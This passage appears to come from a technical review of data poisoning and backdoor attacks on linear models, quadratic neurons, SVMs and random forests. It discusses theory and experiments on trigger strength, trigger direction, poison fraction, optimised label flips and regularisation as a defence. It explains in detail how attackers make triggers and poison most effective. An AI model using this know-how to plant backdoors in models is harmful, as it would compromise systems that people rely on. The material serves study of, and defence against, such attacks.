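These theorems assume a learner that must fit every training example, which a regularised learner need not do. Manoj and Blum examine a regularised learner that looks for linear weights w with norm (length) at most 1/γ that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. γ is the largest margin, or distance from the boundary to the nearest input, that any linear boundary can achieve on the clean data. If the trigger moves inputs by no more than γ, and the training set contains enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted weights can fit them all.

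To fit both clean and triggered examples, the weights w must give some input a score at least 1 on one side of zero without the trigger and at least 1 on the other side with it, so the trigger must change the score by at least 2. The trigger can change the score by at most the norm of w times the trigger's size, so the norm must be at least 2 divided by that size. For a trigger of size γ or less, the norm must be at least 2/γ, which is twice what the learner allows.

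In the spam filter, γ and the size of the trigger are both 1, so this argument gives a minimum norm of 2, but the true minimum is higher. Clean spam with x₁ = 1 requires w₁ to be at least 1. Coded spam with x₁ = 3 then requires w₃ to be −4 or lower, so the norm must be at least √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. No weights within a norm limit of 2 can therefore meet all the requirements.

But a learner can fail to fit the poison and still respond to the trigger. Shrinking the weights (1, 0, −4) to a norm of 2 gives about (0.49, 0, −1.94), and every message keeps its label, because only the sign of the score matters. A norm limit has an effect only when the learner is also trained to achieve a margin. The weights it then learns depend on the loss function and the amount of poison. The table shows the result for the hinge loss, with x₁ spread evenly over its range, x₂ ignored and one poisoned message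 for every 100 clean ones.

| Norm limit | w₁ | w₃ | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.00 | −4.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.95 | −1.76 | 100% | 42% |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | −0.75 | 100% | 0% |

In this example, a strict limit removes the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy, because the filter can classify spam correctly with small weights but needs a large one for the code to change its output. The attacker can remove the need for a large weight by using a stronger trigger. If ten copies of the code make x₃ = 10, the weights (1, 0, −0.4) fit every example with a margin of 1 and have a norm of only about 1.08. The theorem rules this out by restricting the size of the trigger.

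Manoj and Blum also propose using adversarial training to detect contaminated data. The learner minimises its errors under the worst permitted trigger for each training example and rejects the data if those errors stay high. If the errors become low, the resulting classifier resists every permitted trigger. This guarantee requires the learner to know which triggers are permitted, and Manoj and Blum leave open how far it extends to deep networks. In a trial on MNIST, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned images, as the theory predicts.

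### Why a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

The stronger trigger in the spam example works only if the spammer also puts ten copies of the code in each later email. If he includes it once, the score is x₁ − 0.4, which is positive for all spam, so the filter catches all of it. Many attackers are limited in how strong a trigger they can use after training. For example, a sticker on a real road sign has to stay inconspicuous, but the attacker can use a far brighter version in the training images.

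Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues study this situation for regularised linear models in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026). Their clean data form two bell-shaped clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The attacker takes negative examples making up a share φ of the training set, moves each a distance α in a direction v, and labels them positive. The trigger has strength α only in training, and its strength at test time is fixed. The theory covers data sets in which the numbers of features and training examples are similar, as they often are for images.

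For the squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight that the trained model puts on the trigger is on average

A · α / (B + C · α²),

where A, B and C are positive and do not depend on α. At first a stronger trigger gives the model a clearer pattern to learn, and the weight grows. Later it shrinks roughly as 1/α, because a small weight multiplied by a large trigger already produces the score that the label demands. The weight is greatest when α² = B/C. For small poison fractions this comes to approximately

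α² = (s² + λ/τ) / φ,

where s² is the variance of clean inputs along v, λ is the strength of regularisation, and τ is a number below 1 that accounts for the limited amount of training data. Without regularisation and with 1% poison, the best training trigger is ten standard deviations long. With 0.01% poison, it is a hundred.

The attack success rate for a fixed test trigger also rises to a peak and then falls. Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak at some finite trigger strength also exists for other convex losses, including that of logistic regression. When the trigger is well past the peak strength, adding poisoned examples further lowers the weight on the trigger.

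Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. A poisoned example with a very weak trigger is effectively a mislabelled example, and the model can fit it only by relying less on the real difference between the classes. With a strong trigger, the model can use the trigger to fit the poisoned examples without changing its other weights. With unlimited data and a loss such as logistic loss, the weights approach those the model would have learned without the poisoned examples.

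A larger weight on the class difference improves accuracy because training on limited data also puts random errors into the weights, and these errors obscure a weak class signal more easily than a strong one. Without them, the larger weight would not help, since doubling all the weights changes no label. In a calculation for two classes of CIFAR-10, with about one feature for every three training examples, the random errors produced about 20% of the variance in the model's output. With unlimited data, the errors vanish, and so does the gain in accuracy at high trigger strengths.

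The direction of the trigger also matters. For the squared loss, the weight on the trigger is largest when v is the direction in which clean data vary least. Training keeps the weight small if clean inputs vary a lot along v, because a large weight would add noise to every clean score. If they barely vary along v, little besides regularisation limits the weight.

The formulas of Flynn and colleagues therefore allow a comparison within one model family. For a weak trigger, the weight on the trigger relative to the weight on the class difference is proportional to

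(s_μ² + 2‖μ‖² + λ/τ) / (s² + λ/τ),

where s_μ² is the variance along the line between the class means. Let s_μ² and ‖μ‖ both equal 1, and let the trigger direction have a variance of only 0.01. Without regularisation the ratio is 300. When λ/τ = 1, it is about 4. For a trigger direction with a variance of 1, the same regularisation lowers the ratio only from 3 to 2. A simpler linear model gains most against triggers in directions that the clean data hardly use, which are also the most dangerous ones.

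Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. They used 5% poison and a 2-by-2-pixel patch in a corner, kept the test trigger at a strength of 0.5, and varied the training trigger from 0 to 1.5. The results for logistic regression closely followed the predictions, even though the theory assumes Gaussian data and photographs are not Gaussian. They then trained a ResNet-18, a deep network that the theory does not cover, on 25 random splits of the data. As the training trigger grew stronger, clean accuracy again rose and the attack success rate again peaked and then declined. Triggers in low-variance directions also worked best again. The ResNet-18 results support the direction of each effect for one network and two classes, but not the formulas.

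### Fixed features and learned features

A linear model can only use the features it is given. The same is effectively true of a kernel machine, or of a neural network whose inner layers barely change during training. Most neural networks, however, adapt their internal representation to the data, which theorists call feature learning, and may learn a feature that detects the trigger.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse the smallest model in which this can happen, a single quadratic neuron:

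f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The first term is an ordinary linear model. The second is β/2 times the square of how far the input extends in a direction u, which is the neuron's feature. With β = 0 the model is linear.

The data again form two bell-shaped clouds. The attacker takes a share π of the examples in one class, adds a trigger of strength α to them and switches their labels. The two classes are equal in size, so π = 1% means that 0.5% of the training set is poisoned. The model minimises the squared loss on unlimited data. The trigger has the same strength at test time as in training, unlike in the work of Flynn and colleagues.

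In the linear model, the poisoned examples give the trigger a weight proportional to π · α when π · α² is small, with α measured in standard deviations of the clean data. At test time the trigger multiplies this weight by α, so the score changes in proportion to π · α². The change levels off when π · α² is larger, but for small π it still depends only on that product. To keep the change constant as π falls, the attacker must raise α in proportion to 1/√π.

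When the neuron's feature points along the trigger, training gives the squared term a coefficient β proportional to π · α², as long as π · α⁴ is small. A triggered input extends by about α in that direction, and squaring this contributes another factor of α², so the score changes in proportion to π · α⁴. The required trigger strength therefore grows only as π to the power −1/4. With 100 times less poison, an attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times stronger against the model with a learned feature, compared with 10 times stronger against the linear model.

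For small π, and a trigger unrelated to the class difference, Seddik and Seddik derive the attack success rate in full:

Φ(−S + q · (1 + 2S²)/S).

S is the distance from a class mean to the clean boundary in standard deviations, and Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If a is the strength of the trigger in standard deviations, then q = πa²/(πa² + 2) for the linear model and q = πa⁴/(πa⁴ + 4) for the one with a learned feature. With S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93.3%, and a success rate of 90% requires these strengths:

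| Poisoned share of the class | Linear model | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

As the trigger grows, q approaches 1 in both models, so both have the same maximum success rate, 98.5% in this case. Feature learning lets an attacker reach that maximum with a smaller trigger but does not raise it. In both models, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², so measuring it would not reveal the backdoor.

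The quadratic neuron is more exposed than the linear model because training can point its extra capacity at the trigger. If u instead stays fixed at a random direction in a space with many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the trigger, so β is close to zero and the extra capacity does the attacker little good. Training does not have to align u exactly with the trigger. Learned features begin to reduce the trigger strength an attacker needs once the overlap between u and the trigger reaches about π to the power 1/4 of its maximum, which is a tenth when π is 0.01%.

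The main idealisation is that, in the theorems, Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction with the greatest overlap with the trigger. They also trained all the parameters together, with S = 1.5 and π = 10%, and the overlap was between 64% and 95% of the maximum, depending on trigger strength. The attack success rate was within three percentage points of the best possible. This is reassuring for a poison share of 10% and unlimited data. At 0.01%, a real training set of 10,000 examples per class would contain one poisoned example, and the calculation does not establish that u would align with the trigger after training on so little poison.

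The image experiments have a similar limitation. Seddik and Seddik took pairs of classes, such as the digits 3 and 8, from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10, and measured their means and covariance. They then drew 10,000 artificial examples from normal distributions with the same means and covariance, and searched for the trigger strength that gave a success rate of 60% or 90%. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. However, the examples were not images, and π ranged only from 1% to 36%, so the prediction for a hundredfold reduction is an extrapolation.

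In the detailed results for MNIST, with π = 1% and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 97% with a learned feature and 15% for the linear model. Clean accuracy was 97% with the learned feature and 85% for the linear model. In theory the two accuracies should be equal, so the models differed in more than their exposure to the backdoor. The linear model's 15% attack success rate is no higher than its ordinary error rate, so the backdoor had no visible effect on it. On CIFAR-10, the learned feature gave a success rate of 53% and clean accuracy of 71%, compared with 33% and 66% for the linear model.

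Another comparison uses one neural network trained in two ways, with its features frozen and with them free to change. On synthetic data and all three image sets, an attacker could use a weaker trigger against the version that learned features, at every poison fraction tested. Because the architecture stays the same, this result is better evidence for the effect of feature learning than the contrast between a linear model and a quadratic neuron.

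### Where the three theories agree

The three papers answer different questions under different assumptions.

| | Manoj and Blum | Flynn and colleagues | Seddik and Seddik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Some function in the class is always right | Two overlapping clouds | Two overlapping clouds |
| Model | Any model class | Regularised linear models | Linear model or quadratic neuron |
| Training | Fits every example | Minimises loss plus a penalty, limited data | Minimises squared loss, unlimited data |
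| Test trigger | Same as in training | Fixed while the training trigger varies | Same strength as in training |
| Question | Can a backdoor exist? | Which training trigger works best? | How strong must the trigger be? |

The linear models of Flynn and colleagues and of Seddik and Seddik behave alike, although the former find that strong triggers backfire and the latter find that a stronger trigger always helps in the cases above. In both models, for small poison fractions and no regularisation, the weight on the trigger peaks when the trigger's strength in standard deviations is 1/√φ, where φ is the poisoned share of the whole training set. Beyond the peak, the weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the trigger's strength. The product of weight and test trigger therefore levels off, and the attack keeps its strength, if the test trigger grows along with the training trigger, but the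 product falls if the test trigger stays fixed.

They also agree that an attacker's trigger is most effective in directions where the clean data vary least. The formula of Seddik and Seddik measures the trigger in standard deviations of the clean data, so a trigger of a given size is stronger in those directions. Seddik and Seddik describe high-variance directions as easier to exploit, but their formula implies the opposite. Their image experiments used the direction of greatest variance, which is the hardest to exploit according to the formula.

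The unused dimensions that Manoj and Blum describe are the extreme case, because the data has zero variance in them. Any trigger there is infinitely many standard deviations long, and without regularisation a linear model can learn it without losing accuracy on clean data. When the classes are Gaussian, every direction has some variance and no classifier is perfect, so the theorems on memorization capacity do not apply. Backdoors still work in that setting, and their success rate depends on the strength of the trigger and the amount of poison.

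The theories give different reasons why a more complex model might be easier to backdoor. It may have more spare capacity after fitting the clean data, it may face a weaker penalty on the weight that the trigger needs, or it may learn a feature that detects the trigger. A developer can change one of these without changing the others. Removing unused inputs from a linear model reduces its spare capacity, while freezing the inner layers of a network prevents feature learning but leaves the number of parameters unchanged. None of the three papers derives how vulnerability changes with the depth or width of a network, or gives a separate theory of kernel machines, which Granziol analysed in 2026.

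The two results also differ on how much more the attacker needs as the amount of clean data grows. Seddik and Seddik present their result as a counterpart to the observation that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, however large the training set. But if the data grows 100-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays constant, the poisoned fraction becomes 100 times smaller, and under their formula the trigger must be about 3.2 times stronger. Manoj and Blum's theorem matches the observation more closely, because neither the number of poisoned examples nor the strength of the trigger has to grow.

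## Experiments with both attacks on linear models, kernel machines and random forests

Khan and Abusaqer tested both attacks on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest of 100 trees. They drew 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing. They trained each classifier separately on the two datasets, first on clean data and then with 5, 10 or 20% of the training images poisoned. For label flipping, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they used the white corner patch described earlier, with class 0 as the target.

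| Data set and model | Clean accuracy | Points lost, 5% flips | Points lost, 10% flips | Points lost, 20% flips | Backdoor success, all rates | Most clean accuracy lost to backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 | 98.6–98.9% | 0.25 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 | 99.6% | 1.15 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.50 |
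| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 96.7–98.8% | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 | 99.3–99.5% | 3.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 99.2–100% | 0.70 |

Flipping 20% of the MNIST labels made logistic regression misclassify 141 more of the 2,000 test images, the linear SVM 99 more and the random forest 15 more. The backdoor worked almost every time on all three models, and clean accuracy usually fell by less than a percentage point.

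### What a single run can support

Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed, so each figure comes from one sample of images and one draw of poison. With a test set of this size, an accuracy near 95% varies by about half a point by chance. The forest's losses are about that large and do not grow with the number of flipped labels, so there is no clear evidence that the attack damaged it. The six-point gap between the forest and logistic regression on MNIST is too wide to be explained by the choice of test images. The ranking of the two linear models is much less certain, because it reverses on Fashion-MNIST, where the SVM also lost more accuracy with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%.

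The forest has a more flexible boundary than the linear models, but that alone probably did not protect it. A full-depth tree can give a mislabelled image's label to any new image that lands in the same leaf, much as the nearest-neighbour classifier did in the worked example.

Averaging is a better explanation. Each tree in a forest usually trains on a different random sample of the images and chooses its splits from different random pixels, so a test image shares a leaf with different training images in different trees. If flipped labels mislead 20 of the 100 trees on some image, and their votes scatter over the nine wrong classes, the correct class still wins easily. Khan and Abusaqer did not test a single full-depth tree, which would have been flexible without any voting.

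### Why linear models may fit false labels

Random flips should hardly move a linear boundary in any particular direction, because when 20% of labels are flipped, 80% of the images of each digit keep the right label and each wrong label appears on only about 2% of them. The damage to the linear models therefore probably came from fitting individual false labels.

For each class, these models learn 784 weights, one per pixel, from only 8,000 images. In ordinary least-squares regression, a model with p weights trained on n examples fits, on average, a share p/n of any random noise in the labels, which would be almost 10% here. Fitting this noise adds random error to the weights. Logistic regression and SVMs use other losses, so the formula is only a guide, but they can overfit in the same way.

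Rescaling may have made this worse. Khan and Abusaqer standardised the pixels for the two linear models by subtracting each pixel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A pixel at the edge of the image that is fully white in just three of 8,000 images then takes a value of about 52 in those three. The model can use that pixel to fit the three images' labels, correct or not, while barely changing its predictions for the other images.

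Logistic regression and the linear SVM can represent the same boundaries, yet the SVM was six points less accurate on both data sets before any poisoning. It may have overfitted the clean labels, or training may have stopped before it converged. Khan and Abusaqer do not state the strength of regularisation and did not vary it. If the SVM did overfit, a stronger penalty should reduce the losses from random label flips.

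### Why the corner patch is an easy trigger

A linear model has spare capacity for a backdoor in the dark corner of MNIST digits, and standardising the pixels makes the patch stand out more. With 5% poison, each of the nine patch pixels is white in about one training image in twenty, so its standard deviation is about 0.22. After standardisation, white and black differ by 4.6 units. If the model puts a weight w on each of the nine pixels, the patch changes the score by about 41w.

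A weight of 0.05 on each pixel is enough to change the score by 2, the minimum needed to cross the margin. The nine weights have a norm of only 0.15, so only a very strong penalty on large weights would do much to stop this backdoor.

A forest can learn the backdoor without large weights, but its trees must split on pixels in the patch. By default, each split usually considers 28 randomly chosen pixels, the square root of 784, which gives it about a 28% chance of including at least one of the nine patch pixels. Over a path of ten splits, the chance that at least one split includes a patch pixel is 96%. Splitting on that pixel is very useful when a group contains both poisoned and clean images, because a single test on a corner pixel separates them. Random choice of pixels therefore offers little protection against a patch of this size, and the vote offers none once most trees have learned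 the same rule.

These calculations are interpretation, and the success rates cannot be used to rank the models. Even in the weakest result, for logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST at 5% poison, the attack failed on only 60 of 1,800 patched images. Even that poison fraction gave the model about 400 examples of a clearly visible patch. Khan and Abusaqer also do not report how often the clean models assign patched images to class 0, so the ordinary error rate cannot be subtracted from the success rates.

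Weaker attacks can reveal differences between models. On the MNIST-based data of Seddik and Seddik, with 2% of one class poisoned, the attack success rate against the linear model rose from 16% at trigger strength 1 to 86% at strength 5, while the rate against the model with a learned feature was at least 99% throughout. Attack success also depends on the task. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024) tested deep neural networks and boosted trees on two insurance problems. A few added examples produced a very successful backdoor on one problem, but an effective attack on the other needed so many that it would probably be impractical.

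### Other tests with flipped labels

The forest's advantage under random flips does not hold everywhere. Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar (2022), in *Data poisoning attacks against machine learning algorithms*, compared six algorithms, including SVMs, logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, on spam, botnet, malware and cancer data. The attacks were random flips and flips chosen by a distance measure. Some algorithms held up better on almost all the data sets, but how each one behaved depended heavily on the data.

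A later study of malware found the opposite order to Khan and Abusaqer. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten models to sort 8,054 malicious programs into seven families, and flipped between 10 and 100% of the training labels in each family. Their random forest started at about 98% accuracy and lost accuracy almost in proportion to the share of labels flipped, until that share reached about 60%. The accuracy of their SVM, initially about 96%, barely changed until more than 60% of the labels were false.

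If 60% of labels are false but the flips spread evenly over the six wrong families, 40% of a family's programs still carry the right label and only 10% carry each wrong one. The right label remains the most common until about 86% of labels are false. A classifier that averages over many examples can therefore stay accurate when well over half the labels are false, which would be impossible with only two classes.

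By the same argument, the forest should have done better than it did. Voting cancels errors only when the trees make different ones, and these trees may have relied on the same few malware features and so made the same mistakes. This is a guess, because Bhargava and Stamp did not examine the individual trees. They also do not name the SVM's kernel, so it may not be a linear model. Their results for boosted trees show that one model may not represent its whole family. One implementation was nearly as robust as the SVM, while XGBoost and LightGBM declined much like the forest.

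Forests also tolerate only a limited number of random label flips. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) reports results for small ensembles of forests on four data sets. With three forests voting together, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points, and flipping 35% lowered it by 9.6 to 15.4 points. The result at 10% agrees with that of Khan and Abusaqer, whose experiment stopped at 20%.

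### What a deliberate attacker gains

An attacker who chooses the poison carefully can do far more damage than random flips. The dictionary attack on the SpamBayes filter already showed this in 2008, and the arithmetic behind it is simple. SpamBayes gives each word a score of

s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter adjusts this score for rare words and then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message.

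For example, a word that occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages would have a SpamBayes score of 0.09, so it would count as a sign of legitimate mail. If an attacker sent 101 spam messages that all contained the word, the share of spam with the word would rise from 0.1% to 2.1%, and its score would rise to 0.68. The same 101 messages can do this to tens of thousands of words at once, because SpamBayes scores each word separately and adding one word to an attack message does not weaken the effect on another.

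Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, meant to keep one particular legitimate email out of the inbox. They added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification in 60% of cases. They tested only SpamBayes, which uses a rigid rule, so the result doesn't show whether a more flexible filter would have done better.

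The attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* copies an ordinary example, gives it the wrong label, and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the validation loss. In tests on pairs of digits, with a linear SVM and 100 training images, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The final images looked like blends of the two classes. For example, a 7 labelled as a 1 lost the slant in its lower stroke.

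Those were selected runs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that in repeated trials with new random samples, an attacker needed at least 4 to 6% of the training data to reach the same error. This is still a large effect, but the training sets were tiny and the attacker knew everything in them.

### Weak and strong regularisation under optimised poison

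Demontis and colleagues used attacks of this kind to compare simpler and more complex versions of the same model. They trained linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear models with a squared loss) and SVMs with an RBF kernel, each with weak and with strong regularisation. The attacker knew the model and its training data, and optimised the poison separately for each version.

One task was to tell the digit 8 from 9, with 500 clean training images. The other was to tell one person's face from those of five others, with 300 clean images. Demontis and colleagues repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data. They counted poison as a share of the whole training set, so 20% on the digits means 125 poison points added to 500 clean ones. The table gives average test errors.

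| Model | Regularisation | Digits, clean | Digits, 5% poison | Digits, 20% poison | Faces, clean | Faces, 5% poison | Faces, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Weak | 4% | 30% | 34% | 14% | 27% | 44% |
| Linear SVM | Strong | 4% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 19% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | Weak | 4% | 24% | 31% | 13% | 37% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | Strong | 5% | 9% | 28% | 15% | 31% | 43% |
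| Ridge classifier | Weak | 5% | 15% | 32% | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Ridge classifier | Strong | 5% | 12% | 32% | 15% | 32% | 39% |
| RBF-kernel SVM | Weak | 3% | 21% | 37% | 14% | 34% | 46% |
| RBF-kernel SVM | Strong | 3% | 5% | 14% | 14% | 18% | 28% |

At 5% poison, the weakly regularised version had the higher error in all eight comparisons (four models, each tested on digits and faces). Clean accuracy was similar within each pair, so the stronger penalty had not made the model useless. The difference was statistically significant in every comparison except logistic regression on faces, where the p-value was 0.10. Demontis and colleagues did not run this test at 20% poison. The p-values they give for 20% are for whether poison made for one version transfers to other models better than poison made for the other.

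The gaps are weak evidence of which model family benefits most from regularisation, because penalty strength varies much more in some families than in others. On the digits, it differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two linear SVMs but only 10 between the two ridge classifiers.

An SVM's own equations suggest why a stronger penalty helps. Its weights are a sum over training examples,

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

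where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and αᵢ is the influence of example i, between 0 and a cap C. Stronger regularisation means a lower cap. Demontis and colleagues note that the attacker's gain from moving a poison point is proportional to that point's α. They used C = 100 for the weakly regularised linear SVM, so a few examples near the boundary can dominate the result. With C = 0.01, the weights have to come from many examples with a small influence each, and no poison point can count for more than the cap.

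But part of the apparent resistance came from weak attacks. Demontis and colleagues also tested the poison made for each model on all the others. On the digits at 20% poisoning, poison optimised against the strongly regularised linear SVM raised that SVM's error to 9%, while poison made for a strongly regularised logistic regression raised the SVM's error to 26%. An attack can therefore get stuck in a poor solution even when the attacker knows everything about the model. A fairer comparison uses the most harmful poison they found for each model, regardless of which model it was made for.

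| Model | Digits at 20%, weak regularisation | Digits at 20%, strong | Faces at 5%, weak | Faces at 5%, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41% | 26% | 44% | 23% |
| Logistic regression | 37% | 28% | 42% | 32% |
| Ridge classifier | 34% | 32% | 43% | 32% |
| RBF-kernel SVM | 42% | 14% | 35% | 20% |

Strong regularisation still helps in every row, though its advantage for the linear SVM on the digits shrinks from 25 points to 15. On the faces at 20% poison, the gaps under the same procedure are only two to seven points. The classifiers have little accuracy left to protect at that level, since one that always answered "someone else" would be wrong for about 41% of the pictures.

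In this experiment, the benefit that Demontis and colleagues predicted from theory outweighed the opposing effect that Koh and colleagues described, in which a heavily regularised model has to compromise between clean and poisoned points. The experiment covered two small image tasks and two penalty strengths per model. A stronger penalty would eventually ruin clean accuracy, and two settings are too few to find the best balance.

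### How the two sets of results fit together

Khan and Abusaqer's most flexible model was the least affected, while Demontis and colleagues found that the more flexible version of each model was affected more. The two results are compatible because Khan and Abusaqer compared different model families, without varying the regularisation of either linear model, whereas Demontis and colleagues varied the regularisation within a family.

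The two studies also used different forms of attack. Random label flips add noise, which a forest can average out and a loosely regularised linear model may partly fit. Optimised points all push the decision boundary in a harmful direction. Stronger regularisation could help a linear model against both attacks, but neither study tested this against random flips.

Demontis and colleagues also tested forests of 100 trees, and their results agree with the other study's. They had no way to optimise poison for a forest, so they used the poison made for the linear and kernel models. On the digits, the forests' error was 5% on clean data and still only 5 or 6% with 20% poison. On the faces, it rose from about 21% to 30%.

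They suggest that the forests may have enough capacity to fit the odd poisoned images without changing their answers elsewhere, but their results give this little support. One forest had trees of unlimited depth and the other had trees of at most six levels, so no more than 64 leaves each, yet the two had almost the same error under every attack. Both forests took a vote among 100 trees, and both were attacked with poison designed for a different kind of model.

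### Poison designed for forests

The usual method of optimising poison follows a gradient, which fails on decision trees because a tiny change to a training example either has no effect or abruptly alters a split. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) search directly for harmful label flips. Their attack flips one label, measures the accuracy of the resulting tree, restores the label and tries the next. After trying every example, it keeps the most damaging flip and searches for the next one.

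A naive search for 500 labels to flip among 5,000 examples requires training up to 2.5 million trees. Calzavara and colleagues save time by retraining only part of each tree. A single flip rarely changes the first split, which depends on the whole training set, but it can change a split further down that depends on a few dozen examples. Their program computes in advance which flips would leave each split unchanged, and rebuilds only the branch below the first split that changes. They extended the method to forests and tested it on four two-class data sets, with 10% of the labels flipped.

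The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The last column shows the scores under bagging, a defence that trains many copies of the forest on small subsets of the poisoned data and combines their predictions by vote.

| Data set | Clean | 10% chosen flips | 10% chosen flips, with bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
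| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Random flips at the same rate had lowered the accuracy of other forests by less than two points. The contrast is far too large to be explained by the difference between F1 and accuracy. A forest's resistance to random flips is therefore weak evidence that it will resist an attacker who knows how it was trained.

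These forests were also easier targets than those in the earlier experiments. They had 2 to 15 trees instead of 100, and Calzavara and colleagues trained them without the usual random resampling of examples, so every tree saw all the false labels. The results don't show how far the scores of a 100-tree forest with resampling would fall. Bagging the same kind of forest improved the scores on all four data sets, which suggests that more voting would help. However, each copy of the forest trained on at most a fifth of the data, so the improvement may come partly from the smaller training sets.

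## Experiments that vary complexity and measure backdoor success

Khan and Abusaqer's corner-patch attack succeeded too often to show which classifier was more vulnerable. Weakening the attack in steps and recording when it stops working can avoid this problem. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà and colleagues do this by varying the weight given to poisoned examples in training.

### Turning up the weight on the poison

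They leave the loss on the clean data D as it is and multiply the loss on the poisoned examples P by a number β between 0 and 1:

w\*(β) minimises loss(D; w) + β · loss(P; w) + λ · Ω(w).

At β = 0, poisoned examples have no effect on training, and at β = 1 they count as much as clean ones. The backdoor learning curve plots the trained model's loss against β. This loss is measured on new triggered inputs, with the attacker's label treated as correct. A steep drop near β = 0 means the model learns the backdoor even when training gives the poisoned examples very little weight.

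A cut-down version of the earlier spam filter shows how regularisation flattens the curve. Suppose the filter's ordinary weights are fixed and give every spam message a score of +1. The spammer adds ten spam messages that contain his code, with labels that demand a score of −1. Training can change only the weight v on the code, so a coded message scores 1 + v. With the squared loss, training minimises

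10β(2 + v)² + λv²,

and the loss on a new coded message comes to 4 / (1 + 10β/λ)². If the spammer repeats the code four times in every message, in training and afterwards, the 10 in this last formula becomes 160.

| Penalty and trigger | Loss at β = 0 | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 1 | Score of coded spam at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, code once | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | −0.82 (passes) |
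| λ = 100, code once | 4.00 | 3.92 | 3.31 | +0.82 (caught) |
| λ = 100, code four times | 4.00 | 2.97 | 0.59 | −0.23 (passes) |

As before, only the penalty limits the weight on the code, and a stronger trigger can overcome the penalty.

### The slope as a measure of vulnerability

Cinà and colleagues condense the curve into one number, its slope at β = 0. They find it with the same reasoning that gave the effect of moving a poison point in an availability attack, except that β changes instead of the point. If T is a set of triggered test inputs with the attacker's labels, the result is

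d loss(T; w\*)/dβ = −(∂loss(T)/∂w) · (curvature of the training objective)⁻¹ · (∂loss(P)/∂w).

The rightmost factor is the poison's pull on the parameters, and the other two convert that pull into a change in loss on triggered inputs.

The expression for the slope is a sum of influence functions, one for each pair of a poisoned training example and a triggered test input. An influence function, a tool from robust statistics, estimates how the loss on one test input would change if a single training example counted slightly more. The slope is therefore the combined influence of the poisoned examples on the triggered inputs.

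Since the slope can be any number, they rescale it:

θ = −(2/π) · arctan(slope at β = 0).

This backdoor learning slope, θ, lies between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means the model does not begin to learn the backdoor, and a value near 1 means it learns the backdoor very fast. In the spam example, θ is 0.99 with the weak penalty and 0.43 with the strong one. Repeating the code four times raises θ under the strong penalty to 0.95.

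A designer can calculate θ for a convex model without retraining it on poisoned data at every setting. The calculation needs examples of the trigger, though, which a real defender would have to guess.

### Linear and kernel classifiers

For their main experiments, Cinà and colleagues trained linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and SVMs with an RBF kernel to separate two classes at a time. The pairs included the digits 7 and 1 from MNIST, aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, and fish (tench) and trucks from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each task had 1,500 training and 500 test images. The digit classifiers used raw pixels as input, while the others used features from AlexNet, an older pretrained convolutional network.

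The trigger was a random patch in the lower right corner for the first two data sets and a faint pattern over the whole image for Imagenette. The goal of the attack was to make the classifier swap the two classes. A linear model cannot learn this from a single trigger, because the trigger adds the same amount to every score and so cannot push 7s towards 1 and also push 1s towards 7. Cinà and colleagues therefore gave each class its own patch.

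Weaker regularisation and more poison both made the curves steeper. When a classifier was flexible enough, its loss on clean images stayed almost constant even with 20% poison, while its loss on triggered images fell sharply. Strongly regularised classifiers generally learned the backdoor slowly.

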